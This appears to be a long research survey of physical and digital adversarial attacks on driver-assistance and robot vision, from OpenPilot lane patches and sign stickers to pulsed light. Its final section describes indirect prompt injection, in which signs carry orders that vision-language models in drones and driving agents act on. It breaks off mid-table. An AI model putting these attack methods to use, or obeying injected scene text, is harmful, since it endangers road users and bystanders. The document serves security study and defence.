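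The researchers showed 100 people images of a local road and asked whether they would take over from the system. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would do so one second before the car left its lane. When shown the road 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, fewer than 15% said they would take over for either of the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean patch. But the participants saw only still images, so they had less information than a driver who feels the wheel turn. The study also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road.

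#### How quickly the car leaves its lane

An attack counted as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. To do so, the car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. The 2.5 seconds come from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act.

On 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patches succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how faint the pattern was. The car reached the edge after about 0.9 seconds on average. A rough calculation shows that this is close to the fastest departure the steering allows. If every frame turns the steering as far as the limit permits, the angle grows in equal steps, and the car's sideways movement after n frames at 45 miles per hour is

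0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

After 14 frames, or 0.7 seconds, this comes to 0.30 metres, enough to reach the lane edge on a local road. At 65 miles per hour, each step has about twice the effect, and the car reaches the edge of a highway lane after 15 frames. The calculation ignores steering delay and tyre grip, so a real car would take slightly longer.

The steering limit protects well against one bad frame but poorly against a series of them, because the car's sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of the time. Delaying the lane departure to 2.5 seconds would require a limit about 40 times stricter, which would leave the car unable to follow an ordinary bend.

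The comparison with a driver's reaction time is less exact. The 2.5 seconds is how long drivers take to brake for a hazard. Someone with both hands on the wheel might correct the steering sooner, but others would be slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. On an empty road, a late correction might still prevent a collision even after the car reaches the edge of the lane.

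#### From recordings to a real car

The researchers tested separate parts of the attack in more realistic settings.

| Setting | Result with the attack | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator, OpenPilot 0.6.6 | Car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run | Car stayed in its lane |
| Paper road at 1:12 scale, real camera | OpenPilot requested 24.5° of steering to the left | 0.9° to the right |
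| Toyota Camry at 28 miles per hour | Car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |

The test on the paper road showed that the pattern still works when it is printed and viewed through a real camera lens. The requested steering angle stayed between 20° and 25° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from a dim room to light as bright as an overcast midday. But the camera didn't move along the road, so the test left out the changing views that make the attack difficult.

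For safety, the researchers ran the Camry test without a patch on the road and replaced the lane network's output with values recorded in the simulator. The test therefore showed what the car does after the network has failed. Lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the car's emergency braking never activated.

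Sato and colleagues suggest that the emergency braking system activates only when a collision is almost certain. The obstacles may also have mattered, since manufacturers design these systems mainly to recognise vehicles and people, and cardboard boxes beside the lane resemble neither. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that no test combined a printed patch, a full-size road and a moving car.

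The researchers tried five simple image filters, including compression and blurring, but at every setting that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They consider comparison with a stored map of the lanes more promising, but someone would have to keep the map accurate for every road, and ordinary position errors would cause false alarms.

### Making the car ahead seem farther away

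Lane centring controls only the steering. Zhou and colleagues attacked the cruise control of OpenPilot 0.8.9, which adjusts speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They assume that the attacker has broken into the car's software or internal network and can alter camera images before the neural network receives them. The attack needs no physical object on the road, so realisability hardly matters, but it has to alter the images as fast as the camera produces them.

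The attack makes the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead shrink more slowly than the real distance, without hiding the car, so the cruise control accelerates when it should slow down. A sudden jump in the estimated distance could trigger an anomaly check, so the search for pixel changes targets the trend in the estimate and keeps the changes within the noise that the Kalman filter expects.

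The attacker has 50 milliseconds to compute the perturbation for each frame. An established gradient attack had time for only five steps per frame and caused a collision in 53.4% of 1,000 simulated runs. Zhou and colleagues changed only the most influential pixels on the car ahead. They also carried the perturbation over from one frame to the next, moving and resizing it to match the car's image, so the search could continue across frames instead of restarting. Their attack caused a collision in every run, while random noise on the same part of the image caused one in 0.7% of runs.

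#### Choosing the moment

Acceleration is dangerous only in certain situations. The attack waits until two conditions hold:

- the headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the attacked car's speed, is below a safe limit of 2 to 3 seconds
- the attacked car is faster than the one ahead.

In the simulations, the attacked car started at 60 miles per hour, 75 metres behind a slower car, a headway of 2.8 seconds. If the car ahead is driving at 35 miles per hour, the gap closes at about 11 metres per second. Cruise control would normally brake at this point, so the attacker needs to interfere for only a few seconds. An attacker can work out these conditions from a general understanding of cruise control, without training a model on failed attacks.

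With the same perturbation method but random timing, the success rate fell from 100% to 3.5%. Timing matters, but this comparison exaggerates its effect. The random attacks began between 5 and 40 seconds into a 50-second run. The dangerous approach comes early, so many of these attacks probably started after the car had settled at a safe distance. They also lasted no more than 2.5 seconds, while the other attack continued as long as the situation remained dangerous.

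#### What emergency braking and the driver prevented

Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. At 30 metres and 10 metres per second, this is 3 seconds. If altered images add 15 metres to the estimated distance, the system calculates 4.5 seconds and brakes later. An emergency braking system that uses the same images as the cruise control can therefore fail along with it.

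Zhou and colleagues added emergency braking, OpenPilot's command limits and a simulated driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after a warning or an obvious fault to their tests. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. In the last row, the attacker sends acceleration commands directly, within the command limits, instead of altering the images.

| Attack | Emergency braking uses true images | Emergency braking uses altered images or is off |
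|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% |
| Established gradient attack | 0% | 0% |
| New image attack | 48.7% | 82.6% |
| Direct commands | 20.3% | 81.9% |

The safeguards stopped both weaker attacks completely. Against the new attack, the driver and the command limits alone prevented 17.4% of collisions. Adding emergency braking with its own camera raised this to 51.3%. The braking activated in every run, but in almost half of them the car was already too close to avoid a collision.

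In the table, direct commands worked as well as altered images when emergency braking was off, so altered images help the attacker mainly because they also deceive the emergency braking, as in a concealment attack. They also make the car's speed change more gradually, which delays the safeguards. When the researchers replayed the gentler acceleration from the image attack as direct commands, with emergency braking on, the collision rate rose from 20.3% to 34.5%.

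The simulated driver was probably slower to brake, and so less effective, than an attentive person. One of the faults that made it brake was a gap shorter than about one vehicle length. When the gap closes at 5 to 11 metres per second, the cars collide within about a second of that point, before the simulated driver's 2.5-second reaction ends. The simulated driver could also react to visible changes in the camera image, and a very sensitive version prevented every collision. But a real driver sees that image only on a screen, if at all, and the road itself looks normal.

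#### Tests with a Lexus

On a Lexus with OpenPilot, the altered images increased the estimated distance by about 16 metres when the car was parked and 15 metres when it was moving. In the moving tests, a second copy of the network processed the altered images, so the attack didn't affect the driving.

The researchers then tested how the attack affected the car's driving. They built a mock vehicle from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear, and pulled it with two small robots. The Lexus followed the mock vehicle safely without the attack but ran into it under attack, even though emergency braking was on. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, less than the assumed reaction time. This test covers more of the steps between the attack and the car's behaviour than the Camry test did, but plastic pipe reflects radar poorly, so a real car might have triggered the braking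 sooner.

In simulation, combining radar with the camera reduced the distance error, but the cars still collided. The Kalman filter that combines the two takes a weighted average, so a false distance from the camera still shifts the estimate, and the filter treats small, steady errors as ordinary noise. Raising an alarm when the two sensors disagree might work better than averaging them.

### Newer software and newer designs

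These success rates are for old software. Sato and colleagues tested their method on three versions of OpenPilot with different lane networks and succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on each. But a patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. An update can therefore make an existing patch less effective without removing the vulnerability, because the attacker can compute a new patch.

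*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) moved this kind of test to version 0.9.7 of the system, then the latest stable release. Its simulated driver can both brake and steer back to the middle of the lane, again after 2.5 seconds. Emergency braking takes priority over the other safeguards. This setup lets researchers test attacks on steering and speed against the same safeguards, which Sato and colleagues' simulator lacked.

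*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a move in driving software from separate modules to end-to-end designs, including models that combine vision, language and action. These designs may have no separate lane estimate for an attacker to distort or a defender to check.

*AD²* (2026) tested end-to-end driving models in a simulator where each wrong action changed the next camera image. Disturbing only some of the frames made the models drive much worse. OpenPilot's steering limit makes one fooled frame harmless, but an attacker evidently doesn't always need to fool an unbroken series of frames. The study also proposes a detector for these disturbances, but assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it.

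Attacks on live images may be too slow to work against some newer systems. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate the car's path directly from camera images. Its pixel changes took about 2 to 5 minutes per recorded drive to compute, far longer than the 50 milliseconds available in OpenPilot. A patch took 15 to 20 minutes, but that delay matters much less because an attacker can prepare the patch long before the car arrives.

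### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Some vehicles, drones and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, shrinks with distance. For cameras a distance B apart with focal length f in pixels, an object with disparity d is at a depth of

Z = f·B / d

The software has to find which point in the right image matches a given point in the left one. It compares the candidates and chooses the disparity with the lowest matching cost C. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every s pixels makes several candidates look alike:

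C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

If f·B is 100, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 5 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 2 pixels, a disparity of 3 or 7 pixels fits almost as well, which gives a depth of 33 or 14 metres. A matching error of the same size therefore changes the estimated depth more when it makes the object seem farther away than when it makes it seem closer.

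Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how cameras sample a scene in pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. When several matches are nearly equal, small effects of this kind can determine which one the system selects. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

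The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Simulations showed that the attack is feasible at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour.

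#### How much of the weakness comes from learning?

The patterns fooled three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with laser measurements, and two classical algorithms, which compare pixels by fixed rules without training. *DoubleStar* (2021) had already reported simulated false depths in two classical algorithms and three learned ones. Because the error also occurs in algorithms that aren't trained, training can't be its root cause. The ambiguity is in the images themselves, and researchers at the University of Florida note that striped fences and other objects with repeating patterns can cause it without an attacker.

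A neural network could in principle resolve some of this ambiguity. For example, the back of a car is one continuous surface, so one section is unlikely to be several metres closer than the rest. Failing to use such clues is a weakness of the network itself, even if the ambiguity comes from stereo matching.

*DepthVanish* suggests that some systems do use such clues. In its tests, the system estimated that a patch with a plain repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away when it was actually at 7 metres, so the researchers had to develop a more elaborate pattern. The area around a small patch may have been enough for the system to find the right match. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead exploited how the cameras sample the pattern, which may explain why simple patterns worked for them.

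The attacks on OpenPilot depend more on machine learning. Random noise almost never caused a collision, while noise computed from the network's gradient always did, which suggests a weakness in what the network had learned. The evidence is weaker for the lane attack, because plain white lines covering the same area as the longest patch succeeded in 54% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the optimised pattern. Misleading lines might well also confuse a lane detector that doesn't use a neural network.

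The cause also affects which defences make sense. Adversarial training might help against perturbations computed for a particular network, but it can't add information that the two images lack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores from the matching step. If several disparities score almost equally well, the software can treat the distance as uncertain instead of accepting the disparity with the best score. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models to respond differently to repeating patterns.

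#### Emergency braking as the target

Emergency braking prevented collisions in the cruise-control study, but the braking in the stereo attack could cause one, because a car that stops suddenly for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Half a second is also too little time for the driver to override the braking.

More sensitive automatic braking would prevent more of the collisions that attacks cause, but it would also be easier to trigger with a false obstacle. Sato and colleagues attribute the Camry's failure to brake in ten collisions to cautious braking, which would also make the system harder to trigger with a brief illusion. Requiring an obstacle to stay in view for more than half a second would filter out the shortest attacks, but at 40 kilometres per hour a car travels 5.6 metres in that time, and it may need that distance to stop in a real emergency.

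## Traffic signs: from altered stickers to cars on sale

The road patch and the altered cruise-control images worked against OpenPilot, which is open-source. Most cars on sale run closed software, so an attacker has to design the attack on a research model and rely on it transferring to the car. Tests of altered traffic signs show how well such attacks transfer. Researchers have run them on image classifiers, object detectors, simulated cars and finally production cars, and the attacks succeeded much less often in the later tests.

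### Making stickers work from many viewpoints

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign can't alter the background behind it, and the sign's size, angle and lighting in the image change as a car approaches. A camera may not register very faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a method called RP2 around these limits. It searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

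λ‖A·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(A·δ)), y*)

Here f is the classifier, and J measures how far its output is from y*, the label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The mask A equals one where stickers may go and zero elsewhere. The first term keeps the perturbation small, λ sets that term's weight, and N penalises colours that a printer can't produce.

The stickers work from different viewpoints because the search minimises the average loss over many images xᵢ of the same sign. Some are photographs from different distances and angles, and others are computer-made variations in brightness, cropping and shape. Tᵢ moves and rotates the stickers in the same way as the sign in image i. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 5 from the side, while another has a loss of 1 from both. A search that used only the frontal view would choose the first pattern,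 but the second has the lower average (1 against 2.55). Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation. It doesn't guarantee success from every viewpoint, because a pattern can fail completely at one distance and still have a low average.

To calculate N, the method takes each colour in the stickers, multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, and adds the products. If a colour is printable, one of its distances is zero and so is the product. For example, suppose a printer can produce only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1). A mid-grey patch adds 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 to N, while a darker grey of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.047.

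Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on two research classifiers that they had built and whose inner workings they fully knew. One was trained on American signs, the other on German signs with American stop signs added. In the laboratory, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 12 metres away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the attacker's chosen speed limit.

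| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the laboratory attacks succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more or less at random instead, the stickers produced the chosen label in only about 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the label was still wrong in at least 90%.

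### A classifier is not a detector

A car's camera records a whole street, so the car needs a detector to find the sign and then label it. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

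Lu and colleagues gave several possible reasons. Cropping an image closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which made the classifier's task easier. A detector places its box around the sign less precisely, which shifts the pattern within the box. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where altering a few pixels has a large effect, and these images did not show the sign's surroundings.

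The researchers had also filmed their own adversarial stop signs outdoors and found that the patterns hardly affected a detector, possibly because the changing scale and angle disrupted them. They thought a pattern that fools a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint, was more likely to exist but much less of a problem. A car that approaches a sign has many chances to detect it, and the driver is in danger only if the car misses most of them.

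Their claim that nobody had built a sign that fools a detector was soon outdated. Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to YOLO, and other teams followed with stronger attacks. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts this exchange, put a pattern of dots on the camera instead of the sign. But fooling a detector in some frames didn't necessarily mean that a car would miss the sign.

### How many frames must the attack fool?

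Suppose an altered sign is in view for 20 frames, or one second at 20 frames per second. The detector misses it in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, and the car's tracker registers the sign only after n detections in a row. Let H(k) be the chance that the sign is still unregistered after k frames. H(k) is 1 while k is less than n, and H(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After that,

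H(k) = H(k−1) − p(1 − p)ⁿ · H(k−n−1)

The last term is the chance that the tracker registers the sign exactly at frame k. This requires n detections in a row, a miss just before them, and no earlier run of n detections. The table gives H(20) for a system that needs one detection and for a system that needs four in a row.

| Miss rate per frame | One detection needed | Four in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
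| 10% | almost 0% | 0.07% |
| 30% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 52% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

If a system needs four detections, raising the miss rate from 30% to 70% increases the chance of missing the sign from 10% to 90%. A modest improvement in a weak attack can therefore make it dangerous. If the system needs only one detection, even a miss rate of 90% usually fails to hide the sign. Designers require several detections in a row to filter out false alarms, but this makes real signs easier to hide.

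The calculation is only a guide, because misses in neighbouring frames are not independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same sign, at almost the same size and in the same light, so if the detector misses the sign in one, it will probably miss it in the other. An attack with an average miss rate of 50% can therefore be harmless or very dangerous. If the pattern always works in the first ten frames and never in the last ten, the tracker registers the sign every time, not 48% of the time. But if the pattern works in every frame on sunny days and in none on cloudy days, the car misses the sign on every sunny day, even if it needs only one detection.

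### Judging the attack by whether the car stops

In simulated stop-sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the published RP2 attack hid the sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 71.2% of frames, but the car always stopped. That figure gives equal weight to nine distance ranges up to 45 metres, and YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, it missed the unaltered sign in about 66% of frames, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

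Wang, Luo and colleagues identified two faults in how the earlier attacks averaged over viewpoints. The first concerns the sign's size in the image. For a camera with focal length f, a sign of width L at distance D appears with width

s = f·L / D

As a car drives from 40 metres to 20 metres away from a sign, the sign's width in the image doubles, for example from 30 to 60 pixels. It doubles again to 120 pixels between 20 metres and 10, but the car covers that stretch in half the time, so the camera records half as many frames. The earlier attacks sampled every size equally often, which gave the second range twice the weight of the first because it spans twice as many pixels. The number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², and the redesigned attack samples sizes in that proportion.

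The second fault was to include distances that don't matter. Hiding the sign has no effect when the car is too close to stop in time or when the sign is beyond the detector's range. The redesigned attack concentrates on the distances between these two limits. The limits depend on the car's speed, brakes and detector. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign. FTE is an attack that Jia and colleagues published in 2022.

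| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original | Sizes corrected | Distances restricted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The 10% result also required an extra penalty that smooths the pattern. Higher speeds generally helped the attacker, because a fast car must detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide. For YOLO v5, the share of frames in which the sign was hidden rose from 41% to 62%, much less than violations did.

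The original attacks may also be more dangerous than their 0% success rates indicate, because those simulations assumed hard braking. At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36. The original attack on YOLO v5 was also simulated with gentle braking and the tracker settings of two open-source driving systems. The car ran the sign in 20% of simulations with one system's settings and 50% with the other's. Some of these violations might have happened without stickers, since YOLO v5 detected an unaltered sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The redesigned attack succeeded in at least 90% of simulations with every setting tested.

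The results for stop signs were also unusually reassuring. In a similar test with a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector, the original attack led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned attack did in 82%.

The simulator dropped detections at random at the rates measured for each distance range, which again assumes that misses are independent. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which could make a tracker lose the sign more often, or could leave stretches between them in which it collects enough detections. A test with continuous video from a moving car would show which effect is stronger. All the detectors were research models, so the results don't show how a production car would respond.

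### Four cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently misled one production car in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the car's machine-learning model. Later tests on production cars also covered one car model at a time, so it was unclear whether such attacks work on cars in general.

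Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't reveal which four they used. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one recognised both. The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks (RP2, FTE and a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues) and used two research detectors to compute stickers for each. They then drove the cars past the printed signs on a car park roof. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs.

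Of the 30 combinations of attack, research detector, car and sign, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both types of sign. One of them used RP2, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had already fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars.

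Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. The researchers also had to reconstruct the attacks because none of the original teams had published their code. The tests measured only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when needed, so they don't show whether a car would have run a stop sign. They also don't contradict the 2019 study, whose attack made a car misread speed limits instead of hiding them.

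#### Signs that a car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically deletes an object from memory within three seconds.

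For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign. If the car needs a time t to do this, drives at speed v and can detect the sign from distance d, there are about m = d/(v·t) separate chances. When the attack hides the sign on each chance with probability h, it succeeds overall with probability

hᵐ

An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If each chance succeeds with probability h, the overall probability is

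1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

With h at 50% and five chances, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false-sign attack 97%. The full formula lets h vary with distance. When applied to measurements on research detectors that the attacker knew in full, it lowered the success rate of RP2 from 57% to 7%, of FTE from 48% to 5%, and of the attack by Zhao and colleagues from 87% to 45%. These are calculations, not tests on cars, and they again assume that the chances are independent.

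The low test speed probably helped the cars resist the attack. The researchers drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances to do so at that speed but only about two at 30 miles per hour. By the same formula, an attack with h at 80% would succeed in 5% of the slow approaches and 61% of the faster ones. The low success rate in the car park may understate the danger on an ordinary road.

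However, memory doesn't explain very well why the attacks failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest it as one major factor, but the only car without this memory resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Poor transfer from the research detectors to the cars' own models is at least as likely an explanation. If so, an attacker with a better substitute model might do much better.

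The same memory could make false signs more dangerous, because a car that briefly detects one may keep it in memory until the car has driven past. Zhao and colleagues had also designed an attack that creates a false stop sign. On research detectors that the attacker didn't know, the formula gives this attack a success rate of 64%, compared with 12% for their hiding attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their study doesn't show how easily false signs fool them.

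The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues belong to neither group, since they make a classifier mistake one sign for another. Their effect would depend on whether a later detection replaces the one in memory. If it does, the attack on a speed-limit sign has to work when the car is close; otherwise, it has to work at the first detection, when the car is far away.

### Attacks with light

An attacker can switch a light on and off, whereas a sticker stays on a sign until someone removes it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several attacks that use light. In one, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. Others cast shadows on the sign or use reflective patches that the camera can see only when headlights shine on them at night. Another attack, GhostStripe, exploits the way many cameras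 read an image row by row. A rapidly flickering light changes between rows and leaves coloured stripes across the sign in the image, while a person sees nothing unusual.

The survey describes most of these results as wrong outputs from recognition models, which is only a model-level success. It also covers phantom signs and pedestrians shown on electronic displays, which can make a car brake suddenly or exceed the speed limit. Cars that remember signs could be especially vulnerable, because a brief image might be enough. *Beyond Crash* (2026) likewise argues for testing attacks over time and by their effect on driving.

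#### Pulsed light and combined exposures

A newer attack targets the camera's own processing, before the image reaches any learned model. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and combine them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The technique relies on the light staying the same from one exposure to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploited this with pulsed light, which adds more light to some exposures than to others. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no access to the camera and no knowledge of how it combines the images.

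They first tested seven cameras without a car, comparing the pulses with steady light and with randomly timed flashes. An iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark images in 50% of frames relative to steady light, and 25% relative to random flashes. A home security camera did so in about a third of frames in both comparisons. It also switched on its own lighting in all ten trials with the pulses, and in none of the 20 trials with the other lights. But most of the HDR cameras produced brighter images or only local loss of contrast. The one camera not using HDR produced severely darkened images in 27% to 30% of frames, but extremely dark ones much less often. Some of the effect therefore comes from strong flashing light in general.

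The researchers then tested a comma 3X, the camera device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car. The image of a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 91%. The image of a speed-limit sign became brighter and never darkened severely, though glare made the scene harder to see. When an object stood ahead, OpenPilot's screen marked the path as blocked without the pulses but displayed no path with them.

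Domeke and colleagues state that they haven't shown a failure of object detection, planning or vehicle control. The car never moved, and they looked only at the path shown on the screen, not OpenPilot's internal estimates. The comparison in the car was also weaker than the one with the bare cameras, because its control trials used no light. Ordinary glare from a bright lamp might have produced some of the same results, and a trial with steady light would have tested this.

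Physical limits make the attack harder on a moving car. In simulation, it was strong only at night, at close range and with the light aimed almost directly at the camera, and it weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in three-quarters of a second. The pulses don't affect radar or laser sensors, but those sensors can't read a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

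The proposed defence is a filter that compares the exposures before the camera combines them and discards one whose brightness is abnormal. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the image's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. Only the longest of three exposures was ever corrupted, which made the test easier. If the pulses affected several exposures, the filter could remove at most one. The unoptimised prototype also took 109 milliseconds per image, about twice the time between OpenPilot's frames. On a real road, a sudden but harmless change in lighting could trigger the filter too, and the camera would then lose detail from a correct exposure.

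## Robots that read: signs that give orders to vision-language models

The attacks on traffic signs tried to hide a sign from a model or make the model mistake it for another. Some newer robots use models that can read almost any sentence and act on it, so an attacker can write an order on a sign. The camera works and the model reads the text correctly, but the model wrongly treats a stranger's sign as an instruction.

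### A model that chooses what to do

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It learns general knowledge from huge collections of pictures and writing, and developers hope this knowledge will help a robot in situations nobody wrote a rule for.

Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, use a vision-language model to choose an emergency landing site for a simulated drone. Conventional software finds flat surfaces and crops up to five of them from the camera image. The model ranks them, and ordinary flight control takes the drone to the first choice. The model then has to confirm from a close-up that the site is safe. The researchers considered it too risky to let the model decide everything from raw images. The model would also be too slow to fly the drone from moment to moment, since the six models they tested averaged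 between 4 and 26 seconds per answer.

DriveLM, a driving agent, gives the model a larger role. The model receives images from six cameras and a series of questions about the objects in the scene, where they are heading and which actions could cause a collision. It then selects an action, such as braking or turning left.

With p for the operator's written prompt and I for the camera image, the model's answer is

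y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The functions f_v and f_t convert the image and the prompt into numbers in a shared space, and the language model f_l processes them together. A word on a poster can therefore influence the answer in much the same way as a word from the operator. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) and similar studies call this indirect prompt injection. The 2026 paper attributes it to the inability of language models to reliably tell data from instructions.

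A robot can't solve this by ignoring all text in the scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out that a genuine "Do Not Enter" sign should override the user's request. The robot sees both genuine and malicious signs through its camera, with nothing to show who put them there.

### Choosing the words, then the colours

An attack that uses a sign can succeed or fail depending on the sign's colours. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025; presented at a security conference in 2026) showed DriveLM a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing. The model correctly decided to stop, but when the researchers changed only the sign's colours, it decided to proceed.

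Their method searches for a sign that works on many images of a scene, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be. With π for the sign's wording and appearance, and g(Iᵢ, π) for image i with the sign inserted, the attacker tries to

maximise the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = y*

where y* is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can query the model and knows its prompt, but not its internal workings. There is therefore no gradient to follow, and the number of possible phrases is enormous.

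The search first narrows the wording to a list of about ten phrases. A second language model receives the target's prompt and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short phrase. The researchers insert the phrase into the images in high-contrast colours, count how often it works and return the score to the model so that its next proposal can improve.

The cross-entropy method then searches over phrases and appearance together. It draws random combinations, tests them, keeps the best and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round. For example, ten phrases might each start with a probability of 10%. If three of the five best signs in the first round use the same phrase, and all five count equally, that phrase's probability rises to 60% in the second round.

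In principle the search can also cover font, size and placement. To save queries, the experiments optimised only the wording and the colours.

### Results for two models

The researchers tested GPT-4o, a proprietary model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the landing task, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded roof with the sign on it. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put a false label on a civilian car. Both tasks used simulated images, while the DriveLM task used photographs of real streets. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim.

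| Task and model | Images used in the search | New images, no sign | New images, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
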